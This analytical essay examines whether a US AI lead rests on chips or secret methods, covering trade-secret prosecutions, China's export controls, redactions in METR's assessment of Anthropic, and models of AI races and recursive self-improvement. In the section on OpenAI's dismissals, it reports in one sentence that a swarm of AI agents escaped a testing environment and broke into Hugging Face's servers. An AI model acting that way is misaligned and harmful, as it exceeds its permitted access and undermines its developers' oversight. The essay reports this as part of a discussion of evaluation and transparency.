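Even if the suit had survived, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what Li allegedly took. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the question of how anyone could prove that a particular stolen file or method shaped a frontier model. Outsiders can't determine a model's data recipe from its finished weights.

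Apple has done better with its July 2026 suit against OpenAI, which concerns confidential information about consumer hardware rather than AI models. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple employees was legal in California, but that using documents they had taken would be a problem. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI denies the theft and accuses a former employee who returned to Apple of taking more than a hundred OpenAI files. But it has agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple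 Trade Secrets [Report]*.

Trade-secret law thus works best against people who copy files. Someone who simply remembers how a training run worked leaves little evidence.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) recounts the evidence at Ding's trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become a Chinese start-up's chief technology officer and then founded his own company in Shanghai. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

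The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. They were secrets about how to train models at scale. A company with plenty of chips would still need such secrets, and chip export controls don't protect them.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. His lawyer had argued that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, but the theft convictions stood. The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria concluded that he had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former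 Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

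The case suggests that prosecution is a poor way to protect a lead. Police arrested Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the first uploads, whereas Chinese models now trail by perhaps four to eight months. Anything useful in the files could have reached a rival long before the arrest, though no evidence has emerged that it did. Prosecution may still deter others, but a sentence of less than a year is unlikely to stop someone who expects to get rich in a country beyond the reach of US courts.

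Sanctions can reach some people whom courts can't. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities, barring Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The law dates from January 2023 and was first used in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* (2026). Losing American money could hurt an investment firm, but sanctions don't recover stolen trade secrets.

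### China's controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries also proposed banning or restricting the export of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any one country.

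AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover deploying restricted models overseas but not offering access to them over the internet. The draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so foreigners could keep using them and studying the methods their developers publish. The controls would mainly affect unpublished methods, cluster software and sales of technology to foreign buyers. Because online access would remain unrestricted, a foreign rival could also still train on a Chinese model's answers.

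A separate decree, in force since 15 September, lets the Chinese authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) predicts that Chinese companies will become more cautious about technology deals.

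Reported restrictions go further than the decree. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, and *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such restrictions make it harder for foreign companies to recruit or question these people. They do not reach Chinese researchers who already live abroad, and may make those researchers less willing to return because they might not be able to leave again.

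### Would controls drive out the people who produce the secrets?

The main objection to personnel controls is that the United States depends on the people they would exclude. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2024) studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, using the country of each person's first degree as a proxy for origin. The table covers the tracker's top tier, roughly the best fifth of the field.

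| Top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

Among those working at US institutions in 2022, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% from the United States. These figures are old and include universities as well as companies, but the leading laboratories probably depend on foreigners just as much. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, all 11 of the new researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to *The New York Times*.

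The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed 100 top-tier Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. They stayed despite the 2020 visa ban and a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran until 2022. Moderate pressure doesn't seem to make established researchers leave in large numbers, but the figure leaves out anyone who decided not to come.

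Keeping AI researchers from going to China does less than it once did. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of about 200 DeepSeek authors found that more than half had never left China to study or work, so DeepSeek could build its models largely with people to whom US visa and personnel rules never applied.

The best-known cautionary example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech who lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. After five years under partial house arrest, he left for China, where he led its missile programme. This is a single, extraordinary case, but it shows that expelling a suspect can give a rival more than the suspect could have stolen.

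The security argument is still serious. A single insider with full access could hand over experiment logs that took a company a year to produce. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can pressure relatives at home, so even a loyal employee may be at risk. A company can do little to detect that pressure or protect anyone from it. The Carnegie Endowment adds that if breakthroughs are close and arrive abruptly, even briefly delaying a rival may be worthwhile.

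The lead formula helps to weigh the two arguments. Suppose a rule restricting frontier research to US citizens keeps methods private for six months instead of four. That adds about 0.9 to 1.2 months to the lead. Suppose the rule also slows the leader's algorithmic progress by a tenth, and enough of the excluded researchers join Chinese laboratories to speed up progress there by a twentieth. Together, these effects shrink the lead by 0.8 to 1.1 months a year, so the loss exceeds the gain after about 13 months. These inputs are guesses, but the slowdown may be more than a tenth if the rule excludes close to a third of the best researchers.

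A narrow rule looks much better. Suppose it covered only the dozens of people who, in Aschenbrenner's view, need a breakthrough's key details, and vetted them whatever their nationality. If it added the same two months of secrecy while slowing progress by 1%, the slowdown would take more than a decade to cancel the benefit. Even a much smaller gain in secrecy would justify the rule. But some of these people are bound to be foreign citizens, so the US government would need a form of vetting that they can pass, which the current clearance system hardly offers.

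## What does secrecy cost outside oversight?

The people who know a laboratory's best methods often also know how capable its unreleased models are and how fast they are improving. Rules that stop them from talking to rivals can also stop them from talking to regulators, outside evaluators and the public.

If a lead comes from chips, a company can explain much of its work and lose little, because rivals would still need the chips. If the lead comes from methods, explaining the work gives rivals what they need to catch up. In the earlier example of a ten-month lead, publishing every method would shorten the lead by 3.3 months. If the methods were worth a factor of four and the chips only a factor of two, it would shorten the lead by 6.7 months.

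A company with secret methods also has a reason to hide how much compute it uses. Anyone who knows a model's training compute and benchmark scores can estimate how efficient the developer is, and rivals who see a surprisingly low compute figure can infer that the developer has found a more efficient method. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

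| What an overseer wants to know | Why it bears on risk | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| How a model misbehaved in tests | Whether the safeguards work | Usually little |
| Training compute | Whether legal duties apply | The developer's efficiency |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | How soon more dangerous models may arrive | How much there is to gain from better methods |
| Bottlenecks and internal forecasts | Whether progress will speed up further | Where to direct its own research |
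| Details of safety training | Whether it would work elsewhere | Parts of the training recipe |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The clearest case so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

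Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

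METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It could also name the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. But METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." The estimates of algorithmic progress would also have helped show how much Anthropic's lead depends on its methods. A company whose lead depends on secret methods therefore has good reason to withhold evidence of that dependence.

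Even so, the public learned things through METR's access that it could not have learned otherwise. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called an overall speed-up above twofold plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People who read only the public version would have been more reassured than the private version justified.

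Companies seem to redact less when the evidence is of little use to rivals. In early 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redactions were important to its conclusions apart from those it marks. Two studies by one evaluator can't establish a rule, but the contrast between them is what one would expect if companies guard their methods more closely than evidence of their models' misbehaviour.

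### Who may see the missing evidence

Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing methods that help rivals go faster would work against that. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on similar grounds.

The argument is weaker when the reader doesn't build AI. On 27 November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, while accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding material from publication but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee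 in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic would be taking some risk, because the committee might leak the report, but without the report MPs have to take METR's word about how fast AI is improving.

White's letter also mentions that Amodei wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors. A regulator could hardly enforce such a limit without measurements like those Anthropic removed.

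### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI and three safety researchers it had fired disagreed publicly about what staff may tell outsiders. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no further details.

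Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

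Both accounts could be partly true. Advice on how to keep a model's behaviour visible may include details of how the company trains it, and people could reasonably disagree about which details are trade secrets. Neither side has published the messages, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was reasonable about what it treated as secret.

The dismissals could harm oversight even if OpenAI was right about the rules. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about their case have already discouraged open disagreement. METR's work at Anthropic relied partly on interviews, and staff who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with evaluators beforehand which subjects staff may discuss. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors,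 but a private evaluator such as METR is neither.

### Bostrom on openness

Such disputes would be easier to settle if safety information and secret methods were separate. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, distinguished several kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought publishing methods, including code and scientific results, would mostly do good in the short run because useful technology would spread faster. But he worried that publishing them closer to the arrival of very advanced AI would shrink the leader's margin until no developer could adopt a safety measure that caused delay and still win.

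Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was plausibly good in both periods, since other developers could adopt them. He found openness about capabilities harder to judge, because it would help society prepare but might also intensify competition.

His worry about methods still holds, which is why Plan A pairs open methods with inspections of computing clusters. But if rivals work out most methods within months anyway, secrecy gives the leader only a few months to work on safety.

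Openness about safety is still desirable, but it is harder to achieve than the distinction suggests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies need enough detail to reproduce each other's safety practices on their own systems, and that published reports rarely provide it. But a full account of how a company trained its model to behave well would reveal part of how it trained the model.

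Secrecy about capabilities has changed the most. Anyone can test a released model, so secrecy now matters mainly for models that a company uses only internally. METR's assessment dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts unreleased and public models on the same timeline. Publishing these dates would give rivals little help in building the models.

### Evaluators inside the company

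In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal and announced in October that METR had begun this work.

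In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banking because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

The November assessment supports parts of this criticism. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also warned that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR criticised them anyway, but a less confident evaluator might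 not.

The whole assessment took about six person-months of labour. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments, which should help with staffing but won't give it any power to insist on access.

Each evaluator also adds a place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a company that doubts an evaluator's security has a reason to show it less.

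Even when an evaluator has generous access, the public sees mostly its verdict. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property, and thinks careful readers of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident could interpret it about as well as its authors. Readers of the Anthropic assessment, published ten weeks later, can't interpret it as well as its authors can.

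### Reports to governments

A law can require companies to give officials evidence that METR can only ask for. California's SB 53 does some of this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

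Companies can refuse to give access when it is voluntary. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

When only officials read the reports, the public can't tell whether those officials understood the evidence or acted on it. Bank supervision has the same weakness. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Other governments and safety researchers at rival companies also can't learn from confidential reports made to one government.

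### Public metrics

Companies could also agree to publish a few figures regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes such measures, including how a company allocates its compute. The most useful figures would help overseers a lot without revealing much to rivals. The percentage of compute used for safety research is a good candidate, because it doesn't reveal the size of the budget or what the researchers found.

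But a company decides which projects count as safety research, so the percentage means little without an outside check like the one Anthropic dropped. Capability scores show that models are improving, but not whether better methods, more compute or AI researchers caused the improvement. The scores are also open to interpretation, since METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed Anthropic's figures.

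Delayed publication could fill some of these gaps. If rivals work out most methods within four to eight months, much of what Anthropic redacted in November 2026 will be far less useful to them by the end of 2027, although detailed data recipes may stay useful for longer. Releasing the rest then would be too late to affect decisions about the models METR studied, but it would let outside scientists check METR's judgement and decide how much to trust its next assessment.

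## How long would a US lead last under each answer?

Rivals seem to work out most new methods within four to eight months. A lead built on secrets can still last for years, but only if the leader keeps finding new ones. A lead built on chips lasts as long as the leader's compute grows at least as fast as the follower's.

### How each kind of lead ages

The earlier formula for secrecy gives a steady lead if every efficiency gain starts out private and leaks after a fixed delay. Because g also includes growth in training compute, the lead is shorter than the delay whenever that compute is growing. For example, if efficiency triples each year, every gain stays private for six months and g is 12, the lead is 2.7 months. At the same g, a steady tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of 11.1 months. To match that with secrets alone, the leader would have to keep every method private for 25 months.

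The table follows both kinds of lead over time. All the numbers are illustrative, and the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Source of the lead (g = 12) | Lead now | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets that leak after six months | 2.7 months | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| The same, but the leader finds nothing new | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times the compute, follower's also grows fourfold a year | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
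| Ten times the compute, follower's only doubles each year | 11.1 | 14.5 | 21.2 |
| Ten times the compute, follower's grows eightfold a year | 11.1 | 7.8 | 1.1 |

A lead from secrets can vanish within months if the leader's research stalls. A lead from chips usually changes more slowly, because a follower needs years of faster growth to make up a large shortfall.

If the leader stops altogether, how long its lead lasts also depends on how the follower makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. That help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan chose the 12 months as an input, so it isn't a finding. But when Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader and keeps the lag at six months, the follower catches up in 4.4 months. After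 a halt, the same measured lead therefore lasts longer against a rival that mostly copies than against one with enough chips to do its own research.

### A company's lead and a country's

If a new method reaches other US laboratories after two months and Chinese ones after six, then with the numbers above, the company that found it leads its American rivals by 0.9 months and the United States leads China by 2.7 months. The United States still leads China when the method spreads to other US laboratories and the company loses its advantage over them.

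The spread of methods among American laboratories may even lengthen the national lead. If four laboratories each find different methods worth a 20% gain a year, sharing them all would raise each laboratory's yearly improvement from 20% to about twofold. Real discoveries overlap, so the benefit would be smaller. Still, a government has less reason than a company to stop engineers from moving between American employers.

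Chip controls also protect only the country's lead, not any one company's, since American competitors can buy the same hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so if either fell behind, the United States would lose little of its lead over China.

There seems to be no public measurement of how much faster methods spread at home than abroad, which is what a government would most like to know. Some channels, such as published papers and the models themselves, spread methods equally well at home and abroad. People who change jobs probably take methods to other American companies more often than to foreign ones.

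### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic uses two scenarios to illustrate its forecast of a 12-to-24-month US lead. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling and offshore access, tightens controls on chipmaking tools and disrupts distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is still growing. If a US laboratory then releases a model as large an advance as Claude Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes stay open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind and win customers worldwide because they are cheap.

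Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict and asks the government to promote exports of American AI. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but the paper doesn't derive the forecast's range, so its assumptions need checking.

The most important one concerns compute. With equally good methods on both sides, the 11-to-1 advantage that Anthropic cites gives a lead of a year at most. The paper also cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and American ones only Nvidia's, the 2026 ratio would give a lead of 10 to 16 months and the 2027 ratio a lead of 12 to 19 months. This supports much of Anthropic's range, but only if China gets almost no foreign chips, whether smuggled, rented or bought with a licence. Chips it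 already owns would also help, though less each year as the total grew.

Forecasts of China's own chip production mostly agree with Anthropic's. AI Futures Project's older *Why America Wins* also predicts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. It is less certain that Washington can and will enforce the controls. Since May it has restricted offshore chip rental, as Anthropic wanted, but it still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

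The other assumption is that the United States can curb distillation. If distillation makes Chinese developers three times more efficient, ending it completely would lengthen today's gap on unfamiliar tasks to roughly 7 to 13 months. So a lead of about a year is plausible if the government closes most of both channels.

A two-year lead is much harder to reach, because it would take at least 144 times the follower's effective compute. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage also produces an advantage in methods, because more chips allow more experiments and AI models increasingly do the research. The upper half of Anthropic's range depends on that argument.

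### Do diminishing returns let followers catch up anyway?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. It compares a leader whose spending on training compute grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Each year, hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The leader's effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year, and the meek developer's grows 3.9-fold.

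Their model predicts pretraining loss from effective compute C:

**Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

The loss can't fall below 1.7, no matter how much compute a developer has. As both developers approach that floor, further compute helps the leader less and less. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to about 0.09 after ten.

The leader's advantage in time keeps growing even as the two developers converge in loss. After ten years, the meek model is only as good as the leader's was 4.8 years earlier. If the leader instead keeps a constant tenfold compute advantage and g is 12, its lead stays at 11.1 months while the difference in loss shrinks by about a third every year.

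Whether the leader's advantage still matters then depends on what people do with the models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that developers' results always converge on measures with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, but not on many measures without one, such as the length of task a model can finish. In a simple model where every step of a task must succeed, an AI can finish tasks twice as long if its error rate is halved, which takes about 90 times more training compute. A tenfold compute advantage lets the leader's AI finish tasks about 1.4 times as long as a follower's can. That might mean 14 hours instead of 10 today, and 14 days instead of 10 later.

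Some dangers depend on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. For these, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls only delay a rival. But in a contest between attackers and defenders, a small advantage may stay valuable indefinitely.

The original paper acknowledges weaknesses in its argument. The loss formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what models learn, so the floor on loss may not apply. The paper's data on training were inconclusive, and the gap between large and small models seemed constant or growing. China's leading companies also spend far more than a meek developer, and their budgets are growing.

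The model treats all algorithmic progress as shared. Secrecy would give the leader a larger advantage for longer. If the smaller developer got only half of each year's gains (on a logarithmic scale), the difference in loss would peak at about 0.34 after 4.1 years, instead of 0.20 after 3.3. The two developers would still converge eventually, as long as some progress reached the smaller one.

### What changes when AI does the research

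So far g has been constant, but AI may already be raising it. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that the benchmark estimate behind this was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

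How this affects a lead depends on who speeds up. If both sides double their pace, a tenfold advantage in effective compute gives a lead of 5.6 months instead of 11.1. If only the leader does, the lead grows, but the usual measurements are slow to show it because they count how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. For the first 11 months, the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it accelerated. After a year, the measured gap would be under 12 months, yet the follower would need 23 months at its old pace to reach the leader's latest model. A stable gap in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that American developers aren't pulling away.

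A small lead could compound because better models speed up research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling research labour, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve times. If their next models speed them up further, the gains build on each other.

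*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) asks whether this could continue once AI does all the research. The answer depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply. An earlier study found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

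Even then, a lead may not grow when measured in months. Suppose the leader's pace of progress rises steadily to ten times today's over 18 months, and a follower goes through the same acceleration eight months later. The follower is still eight months behind at the end, but the leader has made as much progress in those eight months as it would in 50 months at today's pace. A state with that advantage might be able to disable a rival's defences before the rival caught up, which is why Chan and colleagues worry that a modest lead could become decisive.

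A lead can also compound without AI improving itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), simulates two competing economies in which wide use of AI produces data for better models and profits to buy more hardware. Depending on the inputs, the follower either catches up or falls permanently behind. Acting early helps the follower much more than acting late. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so its results are of little use for predicting the next year or two.

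There are also good reasons to think followers would benefit from the leader's acceleration. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, points out in a forum post that if one company uses each model to help build the next, a follower can use the latest released model to build its successor and avoid the cost of all the earlier ones. This goes further than distillation, because the follower uses the leader's model as a researcher. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use American models this way.

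Replies to Whitfill's post suggest that leaders could keep their best models for internal use and sell weaker ones. That would protect a lead better than secrecy about methods alone, but it would mean giving up revenue that pays for chips and would make the weights a more valuable target. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that large leads are unlikely to last if companies can't stop well-resourced thieves and those thieves can use and improve the stolen model, which again takes skill and compute.

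### Why compute may limit the speed-up

AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists running these AI researchers, doing experiments and training new models as separate places where compute could run short. If a laboratory has ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips for experiments, many of the researchers will be waiting for results.

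It is unclear how much this matters. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour can replace compute fairly easily. In another, which accounts for experiments growing with the largest models, progress requires both, and adding labour alone would soon stop helping. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experimental compute alone determines algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of experimental compute also halves growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Because that assumption rules out a purely software-driven intelligence explosion, the model can't be evidence against one.

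METR's finding counts somewhat against the strictest versions, because Anthropic accelerated without faster growth in training compute. But METR's public conclusion that it saw no bottleneck is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Davidson adds that progress would also slow, probably only slightly, because some methods help mainly in larger training runs and compute would barely have time to grow during a rapid software-driven acceleration.

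If compute limits research, chips will become more important when AI does most of the research. A Chinese laboratory can currently make up for some of its chip shortage with talented people. But when AI does most of the work, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips has roughly a tenth of the researchers as well as a tenth of the experiments.

Secrets also become more valuable. A company can't enlarge its clusters much in a few months, so most of its progress over that time has to come from better methods. A method that lets experiments run on a third of the compute is then worth as much as tripling the chips set aside for them, and a follower with few chips would want it badly. The next table shows how faster algorithmic progress would change the two sources of a lead, again with illustrative numbers. Both sides' training compute grows fourfold a year, and methods still leak after six months.

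| Pace of algorithmic progress | Lead from ten times the compute | Lead from six months of secrecy | Compute a follower would need to match six months of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 11.1 months | 2.7 months | 1.7 times as much |
| Twice that pace (ninefold a year) | 7.7 | 3.7 | 3 times |
| Ten times that pace | 2.2 | 5.3 | 243 times |

At today's assumed pace, chips account for about 80% of the combined lead, but at ten times that pace, secrets account for about 70% of it. At the faster pace, the theft of six months of research notes would be a disaster for the leader.

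However, such an acceleration might shorten the six-month delay. A follower with capable AI researchers could rediscover methods sooner, but a follower short of chips could run fewer AI researchers. Chip controls would then extend a lead partly by making the leader's secrets last longer.

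## Does the source of the lead change how hard countries and companies race?

If AI speeds up AI research enough, even a lead of a few months could be decisive, and each side would have more reason to skip safety work that takes time. Chips and secrets affect how far apart the sides think they are and how badly each wants to keep the other from winning, and these largely determine how much safety work they skip.

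### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one.

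Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level.

The calculation is simplest when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the best team is 0.3 ahead of the second and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team must cut its own to 0.3 to draw level, so winning would be worth 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3. The second team then gains nothing by cutting corners, but if the leader were any safer, it would. In general, up to a maximum of 1:

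**Leader's safety = lead in capability / enmity**

The table applies the model's formulas to five races.

| Race | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
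| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

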